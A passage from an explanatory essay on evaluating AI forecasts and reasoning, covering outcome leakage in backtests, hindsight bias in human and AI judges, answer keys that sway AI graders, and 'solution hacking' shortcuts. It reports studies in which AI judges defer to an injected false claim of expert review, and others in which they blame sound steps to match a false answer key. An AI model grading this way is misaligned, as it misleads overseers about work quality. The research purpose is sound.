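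Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that these comparisons can mislead. They tested five leading models only on questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. Models legitimately know more about the period near their cut-off, and this produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot distinguish leakage from legitimate knowledge, however many questions the test includes.

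Their solution is to look for a sudden drop in a model's advantage at its cut-off. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions move past that date, while memorised outcomes should stop there. To measure this drop for GPT-5.5, they used forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 on the Brier scale at its December 2025 cut-off, which suggests leakage. They found no significant drop for GPT-5.4 at its own cut-off, although the test could have missed a small one.

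Even a vague memory of an outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.6² = 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, the forecast becomes 70% and the score becomes 0.3² = 0.09, which removes three-quarters of the error. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's set. A single document stating the outcome improved the other copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063.

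Knowledge cut-off dates are not very reliable either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 when President Biden met President Xi that year. The model replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off, or using only events from after the model's release.

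The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the evaluator could only have confirmed a "no". A model that knows the test date can infer the answer without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of one published question set and 10% of another. They propose keeping a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the time of the test. WorldReasoner could have the same problem, because it includes only settled questions, and a question with a distant deadline can be settled early in only one direction.

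Questions written from later news reports can also give away their answers, because reporters mostly cover things that happened. One data set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that beforehand. On yes-or-no questions from this data set, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy by exploiting such shortcuts.

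Search engines can reveal later events even with a date limit. Website owners update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limiting the results to January–September 2024, and got a page dated January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. The ranking of results can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

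WorldReasoner avoids much of this by using a fixed collection instead of a live search engine. But it filters by day, so it can miss leaks within a day. A fixed collection can also reflect hindsight if someone chose its early articles because they were relevant to what happened later.

### When hindsight enters the grade

WorldReasoner also grades reasoning, but it uses later evidence to do so. After a question is settled, one AI agent collects articles and explains how the outcome came about. Another turns the explanation into a graph of dated events and estimates each event's impact on the outcome and its own confidence in that estimate. The five events with the highest product of impact and confidence are the "key events". A forecast earns credit for each key event that appears in its own graph with a similar description and a date within seven days of the actual one.

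This measure, key-event recall, gives forecasts credit for mentioning events that turned out to matter. Suppose System A forecasts the diabetes trial. The key events might include encouraging interim results if the drug works, or a safety warning if it fails. System A's reasoning grade could therefore depend on the outcome, even though its forecast would be the same. The list can also include events from after the forecast date. Naming one of those and getting its date right to within a week is a successful prediction, which is different from making good use of the available evidence.

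Key-event recall depends on the forecast date. With the same models and tools, it averaged 9.8% at the usual forecast date and 14.4% one day before the outcome. The models had more information on the later date, so the higher recall does not mean they reasoned better from what they had. Recall is also a poor guide to whether a model has information about what happened. With live web access, the models gave the right answer 88.8% of the time but named only 10.5% of the key events.

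Some of the low scores come from strict matching. When Chi and colleagues used a method that recognises paraphrases, recall at the usual date rose from 9.8% to 14.2%. They describe the measure as agreement with hindsight, not proof that a forecast's causal reasoning is valid. They also had people check 492 events in the later graphs. The checkers accepted 68%, rejected 23% for factual errors such as a wrong date or a source that did not support the event, and left the rest undecided. They did not check every causal link or impact score, though impact scores are used in deciding which events count as key.

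An explanation written after the event can also be wrong about what mattered. A list of key events based on the popular account of Kelvin's mistake would have the discovery of radioactivity at the top. A grader using that list would reward a critic in 1862 for suggesting an unknown source of heat, but would give no credit to a critic who found the actual flaw by questioning whether the deep Earth was rigid.

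A fairer list would come from people who know the subject but not the outcome, and who see only documents from before the forecast date. They would write down what a careful forecaster should consider, including evidence that might turn out to be misleading. For the diabetes drug, their list would include the good pilot trial and the success rate of earlier drugs, and it would be the same whether or not the drug went on to work.

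## Keeping the answer from the evaluator

Someone who knows that the diabetes drug failed will find it hard to give System A's forecast of success the mark it deserved before the trial ended. One reason is outcome bias, which is rating a decision or argument better or worse because of how it turned out. Another is hindsight bias, which is believing, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. The simplest protection is to grade the reasoning without knowing the answer, but this is harder to arrange for an AI judge than for a person.

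### Outcome and hindsight bias in people

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments in which undergraduates read about other people's medical decisions or bets with money, and how they turned out. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The operation succeeded in one version of the story, and the patient died in another.

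Depending on the experiment, the students rated the quality of the thinking, the decision-maker's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They gave higher ratings when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. When Baron and Hershey asked, students said that outcomes should not affect these ratings.

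The first experiment had only 20 participants, who each judged 15 medical cases and saw both good and bad outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people, who each saw only one version, and found the bias again. The change matters because someone who sees both versions can notice that only the outcome differs and try to be consistent, whereas an evaluator normally sees only one outcome.

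Hindsight bias affects how people read the evidence. Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave people a passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the background. Four other groups each also read one supposed ending: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. All five groups then estimated how likely each ending had been. On average, readers who had only the background gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%.

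False endings had the same effect as true ones. The reported ending also changed which facts in the passage seemed relevant, which is a serious problem for anyone grading the use of evidence. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people what they would have answered without knowing the ending, or what other people had answered. In both cases, they overestimated how likely the reported ending would have seemed, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

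Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, a 2025 study, concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than its size in any one experiment.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

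A good argument for letting outcomes count is that a judge rarely knows everything the decision-maker knew, and the outcome may reveal something about what the judge doesn't know. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) later examined when such judgements are justified.

Suppose a hospital reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a surgeon had good reasons to operate that are missing from the file, such as how the patient looked that morning. Suppose also that 5% of patients die when the surgeon has good reasons and 20% die when the surgeon does not. If the patient dies, the odds that the reasons were good fall from 4:1 to 1:1 (4 × 5/20), a probability of 50%, so the reviewer is right to think less of the decision. If the patient lives, the probability rises only slightly, to 83%.

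If the file is complete, the reviewer can judge the reasons from it and gains nothing from knowing about the death. Baron and Hershey's students had complete information in this sense, so the effect of outcomes on their ratings was a bias. An evaluator with an AI system's evidence, search log and reasoning trace is close to this position, but one with only the final answer is not. Even a complete file helps only a judge who can understand it. For example, learning that the answer to a calculation is wrong can alert a judge to a mistake it missed in the working.

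The same question arises when language models learn from their own results. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 models routine tasks, such as sending invoices, with a choice of two tools. In a log of past runs, the better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent had sensibly picked the better tool, which then failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from this run, as some AI agents do to improve themselves. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the lesson and a report of the failure, and chose a tool for the next run.

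It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Some of this may have been reasonable caution, because a recent failure can mean that a tool has just broken. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, which ruled out this explanation. The lesson still raised the rate by about 4 percentage points in those tasks, which is clearly an error. It raised the rate by 18 points in the other half, where it is debatable whether the effect was an error.

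After such a lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Opus wrote in one lesson, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on the next choice.

Nakayashiki tried two remedies. The first, telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%. The second replaced separate instructions for successes and failures with a single instruction that also allowed the model to say nothing needed to change, which reduced the figure to 3.1%. Originally, the model was told to write recovery procedures after a failure, which assumes that something needs fixing. An evaluator who asks a judge "what went wrong here?" makes the same assumption.

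### Correct answers with planted flaws

To test how well a correct answer hides bad reasoning, *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* took correct solutions to mathematics problems, mostly at school level, and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer. This produced 1,001 flawed solutions, called the VAIR set (for "valid answer, invalid reasoning"). Some solutions lack an essential step, and others have their steps in random order. In a third group, a fact that the solution uses was removed from the question. The last group contains circular arguments that merely assert the answer in impressive language.

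Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3. The instructions reserved 3 for flawless work and included examples of flawed solutions with correct answers. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. A group of 195 recruited participants also used this scale on a sample of the easier problems.

| Grader | Share of flawed solutions caught |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
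| People (easier problems only) | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the undamaged solutions, and caught at least 97.4% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. The people solved 80.8% of their problems, and their rate of catching the flaws was only about six points lower. But the people had easier material, so these results don't show that they are better graders than the best models. They were also close to chance on solutions with a missing step, a kind of flaw that graders can reasonably disagree about.

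Accepting the circular solutions is harder to excuse. One problem asks how many trucks Jeff has if he has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that the answer must be 20. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and, in its explanation, credited the student with an equation the student had never written.

Process reward models, which specialise in grading steps, did no better. The study tested three of them, along with Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. They caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flawed solutions. The best, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, caught 93.8% when the answer was also wrong.

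The paper suggests two reasons. These models may score each step on its own without checking that it follows from the earlier ones. Their training labels may also depend on outcomes. To avoid paying people to label steps, developers often have a language model continue a solution from a given step many times, then score the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A strong model can repair a bad step and still reach the right answer, so the bad step gets a high score. If this is the cause, a process reward model can learn to grade outcomes from labels meant to grade the process.

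### Does the correct answer cause the mistake?

The low scores could mean that the planted flaws are hard to spot. To test this, *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* examined the internal workings of four open-weight models, which researchers can inspect and change. It took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer without changing the reasoning. This changed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect", depending on the model.

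The study then changed only the model's internal representation of the answer, not the text. It recorded the model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) at the position of the wrong answer, then inserted them at the same position while the model processed the solution with the right answer. This changed between 52.2% and 85.6% of the verdicts, so the answer is a cause of the error.

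A wrong answer is reason enough to reject a solution, whatever the reasoning is like, so a changed verdict does not prove that the model found the original flaw. But in their written explanations, the models also overlooked or excused the flawed steps less often after the swap and rejected them more often. Another language model classified these explanations, and it agreed with human labels only about three-quarters of the time.

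The study also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model was treating a solution as valid. For gpt-oss-20B, the classifier was up to 89% accurate on solutions that the model had graded correctly. When the model was about to accept a flawed solution, the classifier's estimate that the model was treating it as valid rose from near 50% to above 80% as the model reasoned, so further reasoning made the model more confident in the wrong verdict.

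### Giving the judge an answer key

Evaluators often hand an AI judge the correct answer, expecting it to help. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with their 237 physics solutions and eight AI judges, who had to decide whether each solution contained an error and, if so, which step went wrong first. The judges saw the same solutions under several conditions:

| What the judge knew | Balanced accuracy | First error located exactly |
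|---|---|---|
| No answer key | 0.637 | 26% |
| An answer described as unverified | 0.712 | 29% |
| An answer certified as correct | 0.796 | 38% |
| No key at first, then the certified answer | 0.783 | 42% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags and the share of clean ones that it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Judges given the certified answer caught more errors, but almost all of the improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, where detection rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, detection fell from about 52% to 44%. This could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 3, but there was no sign of an improvement.

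A judge can benefit from an answer key without knowing any physics. A program that ignores the reasoning and flags a solution whenever its answer differs from the key would flag the 83 solutions with wrong answers, miss the 24 with errors but right answers, and pass all 130 clean ones. It would catch 78% of the flawed solutions, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.888, higher than the average AI judge's with the same key.

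Giving judges the certified answer also hides differences between them. Without it, Claude Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844 and the much smaller Qwen3-32B had 0.528, barely above guessing. With it, Claude Fable 5 caught 99% of the solutions with wrong answers and Qwen3-32B caught 96%. An evaluator who tested them only on those solutions would think they were nearly equal.

There were only 24 solutions, and most of their errors did little harm. The argument for the answer failed in only two. In one of them, the question was how a violin's resonance frequency changes when the player fits a mute. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down". The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass. Two such lucky successes are too few to show how well judges catch them.

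### The swapped-answer test

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues also kept each solution the same and changed only the answer key. They told seven of the judges that the wrong answers in 82 solutions were certified as correct. With this false key, the share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key.

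The false key even led judges to pass solutions in which they had already found the error. In 177 cases, a judge working without a key had correctly identified the faulty step. The judges passed only 2 of these solutions when given the true key, but 98 when given the false one.

The reverse swap paired each of 50 clean solutions with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and certified that answer as correct. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a sound step in the middle of the solution instead of just reporting that the answer did not match. A reader who saw only the judge's comments would think it had found a mistake in the physics.

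Yeadon and colleagues accept that relying on the key is not necessarily irrational. The judges had been told that the key was correct, and a solution that contradicts a reliable key does contain an error. But a score obtained with a key measures both the ability to check the argument and the ability to compare answers. The false key misled better judges too. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions without a key and 19% with the false one. False keys also occur outside experiments, as the faulty official answers in the physics benchmark showed.

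### Telling a judge to ignore what it knows

The evaluator could ask a judge to set aside an outcome it has already seen, but Fischhoff's participants could not do this well. Jhang (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. The models first rated how likely each outcome was. In separate sessions, Jhang told them which outcome had happened and asked them to ignore it and predict from the situation alone.

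Human hindsight bias would raise the second rating, but the rating fell in all four set-ups where Jhang formally tested for a rise: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The statistical bounds imply an average fall of at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the set-up. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang does not identify a cause. The situations also come from a public data set that the models could have seen in training. When Jhang left out the instruction to ignore the outcome, Sonnet's ratings were 3.9 points higher.

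Language models may still be subject to hindsight bias. Nakayashiki cites an earlier experiment on legal responsibility in which models showed much larger hindsight effects than people. Even when a model overcorrects and gives too low a rating, knowing the outcome has changed its rating.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured this difference directly for another kind of information. They asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured each answer in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes". Including race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 logits on average. When they told the model to ignore those details, its answers were 4.64 logits from the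 ones it gave without seeing them. When they asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender, the distance was 9.24 logits.

These instructions reduced some of the systematic bias towards particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from what the model would have said without knowing race and gender. Showing GPT-4.1 a version of the case without those details later in the same conversation did not help either. A new copy of the model that receives only the edited case never sees them. Both models are old, and race and gender are not outcomes, but an outcome can easily be hidden in the same way, by starting a new session and leaving it out.

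### Grade, record, then reveal

An evaluator can turn these findings into a short procedure.

1. Remove the outcome and the answer key from the material, along with anything published after the evidence cut-off.
2. Give the rest to a judge in a new session. Ask whether the reasoning is sound, where the first serious fault is, and how probable the conclusion is on the evidence.
3. Save this verdict so that nobody can change it.
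4. Reveal the outcome and ask for a second verdict, which the evaluator stores next to the first one.

The first step should also withhold other people's opinions from the evaluator. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had finished a task. They added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and the type of task. In most of the cases where the two Claude judges changed their verdict, they checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

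The evaluator should also remove the name of the system that wrote the answer. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight models that, like Jev, return probabilities instead of text. Several favoured an answer when the prompt attributed it to a famous model or claimed that most people preferred it.

The second verdict is useful because an answer key helps a judge find mistakes it missed. When Yeadon and colleagues revealed the certified answer after a blind verdict, the judges located the first error in more solutions than in any other condition. Of the flawed solutions they had initially passed, they then flagged 94% of those with wrong answers but only 18% of those with right answers.

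Revealing the answer also made judges drop correct criticisms. Yeadon and colleagues compared it with a control in which they only invited the judges to reconsider. Seeing the answer led judges to withdraw an extra 41% of their flags on clean solutions, which was an improvement, but also an extra 19% of their flags on flawed solutions with right answers. Those correct criticisms would have been lost if the second verdict had replaced the first.

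A disagreement between the blind verdict and the outcome means different things for different questions. If the judge finds no fault in a calculation but the answer turns out to be wrong, the judge has missed something and should look again. If the judge finds no fault in System A's diabetes forecast but the forecast turns out to be wrong, it may be a well-reasoned error, with no fault to find. A fault that the judge reports only after learning the outcome needs a further check. The evaluator can describe it to a second judge who doesn't know the outcome and ask whether it was a fault given the evidence available at the time.

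The swapped-answer test is also worth running on a sample of solutions before relying on a judge that sees a key. The test needs no new solutions or labels. If the verdicts change when only the key changes, the judge's comments on individual steps are poor evidence about those steps.

### Results-blind peer review

Scientific journals have tried a similar procedure with human reviewers. In a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods before they collect the data. Reviewers assess the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Other journals review finished studies with the results removed.

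*Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (Emerson and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial that provides the most direct evidence that results affect reviewers. Reviewers for two orthopaedic journals received one of two versions of an invented paper. Both had the same methods and planted errors, but one reported that a treatment worked better and the other reported no difference. Publication was recommended by 97% of reviewers of the positive version and 80% of reviewers of the no-difference version. Reviewers also found about half as many errors in the positive version (0.41 per review against 0.85) and scored its methods higher. An AI judge makes much the same mistake when it overlooks a flaw because the answer is right.

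Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that in psychology the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked researchers to rate published papers of both kinds, and registered reports scored as well or better on every measure of quality. Those papers' authors had also chosen their own format, so neither comparison isolates the effect of hiding the results.

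Reviewers of a registered report assess the plan before the results exist, so nobody can leak, guess or remember them. Blind grading of AI outputs usually lacks this protection, but an evaluator has it when grading the diabetes forecasts while the trial is still running.

### When the judge can work out or remember the answer

The model judges in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* had no answer key, as in the procedure above, but they still excused bad reasoning when the answer was correct, because they could solve the problems themselves. On a substantial share of the flawed solutions, they first worked out the answer and then checked that the solution's answer matched. Hiding the key therefore does little when the judge finds the question easy. A judge that cannot solve the problem avoids this error, but it may also be unable to follow the argument.

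The solution's own conclusion could be hidden as well. Yeadon and colleagues tested a version of this by showing judges one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. Balanced accuracy was 0.614, slightly below the 0.637 for judges who saw the whole solution without a key. But the step-by-step judges also had to make a separate decision at every step, which gave them more chances to raise false alarms, so the result does not isolate the effect of hiding the conclusion.

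For forecasts, the greater danger is that the model already knows the outcome. It cannot calculate whether the diabetes drug will work, but the results may have been in its training data. *HindsightBench* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked to reason as if it were September 2008 but silently uses its knowledge of the following months. The benchmark tests for this from the outside and has compared 15 models. A full test of a mid-priced commercial model cost between $19 and $30. Its main measure can change when a provider runs the same model at lower numerical precision, so a result that shows no leak in one version may not hold for another. The same leaks can affect the model that judges the forecast, so it too needs a training cut-off before the outcome and no access to the live web.

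In famous cases, no judge is unaware of the answer. Every person and model that could assess Kelvin's argument, for example, knows that the Earth is far older than he thought. Whoever runs the evaluation could disguise the case by changing the names and the subject, much as Fischhoff chose a war that his readers had never heard of. They could also tell different judges different outcomes and compare the verdicts. This measures how much the outcome influences the judges, although none of them is blind.

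Hiding the answer also cannot make a poor judge competent. Without an answer key, the eight judges in the physics experiment had balanced accuracies between 0.525 and 0.844, and on average they identified the exact step where a flawed solution first went wrong only about a quarter of the time.

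## Checking a derivation step by step

In mathematics, physics and engineering, an evaluator can check most steps of a solution against known rules, without waiting for an outcome. Deciding what counts as a bad step is harder. A false statement is the clearest case, but evaluators disagree about whether skipping a proof or finding the answer by trial and error is also a fault.

### Marking the first false step

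Yeadon and colleagues asked two separate questions about each of their physics solutions. One was whether the final answer was right. The other was which numbered step, if any, was the first to contain a false statement about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. Their rules cover most of the awkward cases:

| What the solution does | Is it an error? |
|---|---|
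| Tries an approach, finds that it doesn't work and drops it | No |
| Makes a false claim while trying that approach | Yes |
| States something plausible without proving it | No |
| Skips a derivation and then states a false result | Yes |
| Adds a true but irrelevant remark | No |
| Adds a false but irrelevant remark | Yes |
| Makes a false claim and corrects it later | Yes |

Suppose a body in a problem falls from height *R*, but step 2 of the solution uses 2*R*, and the later steps use 2*R* consistently. Step 7 then contains a separate mistake that determines the final number. The first false step is still step 2. Looking for the first false step means graders don't have to decide which mistake did the most damage, a judgement that Yeadon and colleagues expected to be less reliable.

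Even so, graders often disagree about which step contains the error. In the pilot mentioned earlier, pairs of annotators agreed at a rate of 0.859 on whether a solution contained an error but only 0.434 on the exact step. Agreement on the step rose to 0.643 when neighbouring steps counted as a match. When the annotators discussed their differences, the largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploration.

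These figures limit how much anyone should trust a single grade. Suppose all annotators are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement of 0.859 means each is right about 92% of the time (0.924² + 0.076² = 0.859). When asked for the exact step, two annotators who are both right name the same one, so agreement is at least the square of their accuracy, and each is right at most 66% of the time.

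When flaws are rare, an annotator error rate of 8% can make a large share of the flags false. Of the 154 physics solutions with right answers, 24 contained an error. An annotator who was right 92% of the time would flag about 22 of those 24, but also about 10 of the 130 without errors, so nearly a third of the flags would be false. A majority vote of three such annotators would be right about 98% of the time, but only if they did not share misunderstandings.

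Finding the first false step also doesn't show how much the error damages the argument. Of the 24 errors behind right answers, two undermined the argument. The other 22 did little harm: eight were in an abandoned approach or corrected later, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that did not affect the result. In one of these slips, a model put the same wrong factor, equal to +1 or −1, into two expressions. Multiplying the expressions squared the factor, which made it 1.

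*OPV* (2025), a paper on verifying long solutions, gives graders more lenient instructions. A wrong step counts as correct if the solution later corrects it, and a solution passes if its conclusion is right and at least one of its approaches is sound. Under these rules, the eight abandoned or corrected errors would not count, and the share of correct physics answers with an error in the derivation would fall from 16% to 10%. An evaluator can avoid choosing between the two rules by recording where the first false step is and whether the answer depends on it.

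### One slip against two cancelling errors

A puzzle from a Chinese mathematics contest shows why the second of those records matters. A station has four passwords, A, B, C and D. Each week it picks one at random from the three it did not use the week before. If it uses A in week 1, what is the probability that it uses A in week 7?

Let *Pₙ* be the probability that the station uses A in week *n*. It can use A next week only if it is not using A now, and it then picks A one time in three:

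*Pₙ₊₁ = (1 − Pₙ) / 3*

Starting from 1, the probabilities for weeks 2 to 7 are 0, 1/3, 2/9, 7/27, 20/81 and 61/243, so the answer is 61/243, or about 25%.

Solution 1 uses this rule correctly up to week 5. For week 6 it has 1 − 7/27 = 19/27 instead of 20/27. It then gets 19/81 for week 6 and 62/243 for week 7.

Solution 2 uses a general formula instead. The correct formula is *Pₙ* = 1/4 − (9/4)(−1/3)ⁿ, but Solution 2 has a plus sign after the 1/4. It then evaluates (−1/3)⁷ as 1/2187 rather than −1/2187. The two sign errors cancel, giving the correct answer of 61/243.

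| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 62/243 (wrong) | 61/243 (right) |
| First false step | The subtraction for week 6 | The general formula |
| Answer after correcting only that mistake | 61/243 (right) | 121/486 (wrong) |

Outcome-based grading passes Solution 2 and fails Solution 1, but a grader who reads the steps should rank Solution 1 higher. Solution 1 deserves credit for the rule and for weeks 2 to 5, and should lose marks only once, because its week 7 figure follows correctly from its week 6 figure. The subtraction error is still not a well-reasoned one, since a careful solver would have avoided it. Solution 2 deserves little credit for its answer, because both steps that produced it are false. Testing its formula on week 1, the only week whose answer was known, would have exposed the mistake, because the formula gives a probability of −1/2.

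*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that made both of the sign errors in Solution 2, and it classes the model's solution as flawed. But the model had already reached 61/243 by working through the weeks correctly, and it made the errors afterwards, when it used the formula as a check. The check was worthless, but the answer did not depend on it. A grader looking for the first false step would flag this solution, while a grader following the instructions in *OPV* would pass it because one of its two approaches is sound.

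### Is an omitted step a flaw?

Guo and colleagues built MathOlympiadEval, a set of 204 competition problems with solutions by two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students who had the official answers labelled the solutions, and different annotators reviewed each label over three rounds. A solution passed only if every step followed from the earlier ones with no logical gaps.

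On the 146 problems that asked for an answer rather than a proof, the models were right 80.1% of the time, but only 39.7% of their solutions had reasoning that passed, so about half of the right answers had flawed reasoning. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had reasoning that passed, but 84% of the right answers in the physics study had no false step. The two studies also covered different subjects and models, so the treatment of gaps explains only part of the difference.

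One contest problem asks for the largest possible root, *m*, of *x*⁵ − 10*x*³ + *ax*² + *bx* + *c* when all five roots are real. The model assumed that the other four roots were equal, which gives *m* = 4, and asserted correctly, but without proof, that no larger value was possible. Guo and colleagues therefore classed the solution as a guess.

The missing proof is short. The coefficients imply that the five roots add up to 0 and their squares add up to 20. The other four roots therefore add up to −*m*, and their squares add up to 20 − *m*². Four numbers that add up to −*m* have squares that add up to at least *m*²/4. Therefore 20 − *m*² ≥ *m*²/4, so *m* is at most 4.

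The model's assertion would probably not count as an error under the physics rules, because it is plausible and true. A strict grader could still object that the output never shows the "discriminant analysis" it cites for the result.

Graders have good reason to count this gap against the solution. When a problem asks for a maximum, most of the work is showing that no larger value is possible, and the written solution gives no evidence that the model could do this. But every proof leaves something out, and how much it may leave out depends on the reader. If graders penalise every omission, models can gain marks just by writing more.

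A grader can separate the two issues by labelling each step as supported, unsupported or false, then reporting the results with and without the unsupported steps. If the system is still available, the grader can also ask it to fill in the missing step. A good reply shows that the system could work out the step, but not that it did so the first time.

Some test sets avoid the question by leaving out unclear cases. When Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) adapted problems from an existing mathematics and science set for *FindTheFlaws*, they dropped worked solutions with too little detail to verify. For another part of the collection, they asked experts to write flawed solutions with a clear first error that other experts would also pick. This makes grading easier, but an AI judge that does well on such errors may do worse on models' own errors, where even physicists often disagree about which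 step is the first error.

### Right answers by shortcut

A solution can also contain no false step and still avoid the work that the problem was designed to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* calls this "solution hacking" and identifies it with three questions about a solution that has the right answer:

1. Does a shortcut replace an essential step that the problem was meant to test?
2. Does it bypass the skill in question, as opposed to using that skill in an unexpected way?
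3. Does the reasoning fail to establish the answer, for example by showing only that a guess fits some of the conditions?

Testing candidate answers can be a shortcut or a legitimate method, depending on whether the solution shows why its answer has to be right. When asked to identify a thallium salt, one model recalled thallium sulphate and checked that it was 81% metal, as the question required. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). On a similar question, a second model derived an equation for the unknown metal's mass before trying iron, then checked every condition and ruled out the other candidates.

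In the study, 21 experts with PhDs in mathematics, physics and chemistry judged which of 300 solutions in those fields contained shortcuts, without knowing how an AI judge had rated them earlier. They found shortcuts in 35% of the solutions, but the sample deliberately included many that the AI judge had flagged, so this figure does not estimate how common shortcuts normally are. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the study cannot show how often a second expert would have agreed.

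The study measured the natural rates by majority vote of three AI judges. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, because the judges were not told which answers were right. Among solutions with right answers, the share flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

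The study then removes those right answers from each model's score:

*derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of right answers that used a shortcut)*

GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of the harder problems right, but 21% of those right answers used a shortcut, so its adjusted accuracy is 38.0%. Kimi K3 was slightly less accurate, at 46.9%, but used fewer shortcuts, and its adjusted accuracy of 41.7% is the highest of the eleven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also moves ahead of GPT-5.5, at 40.4%, but that comparison is less fair because Gemini was one of the three judges and could not judge its own work. Flagging one of its solutions took a unanimous vote of the other two judges, while flagging one of GPT-5.5's took two votes out of three.

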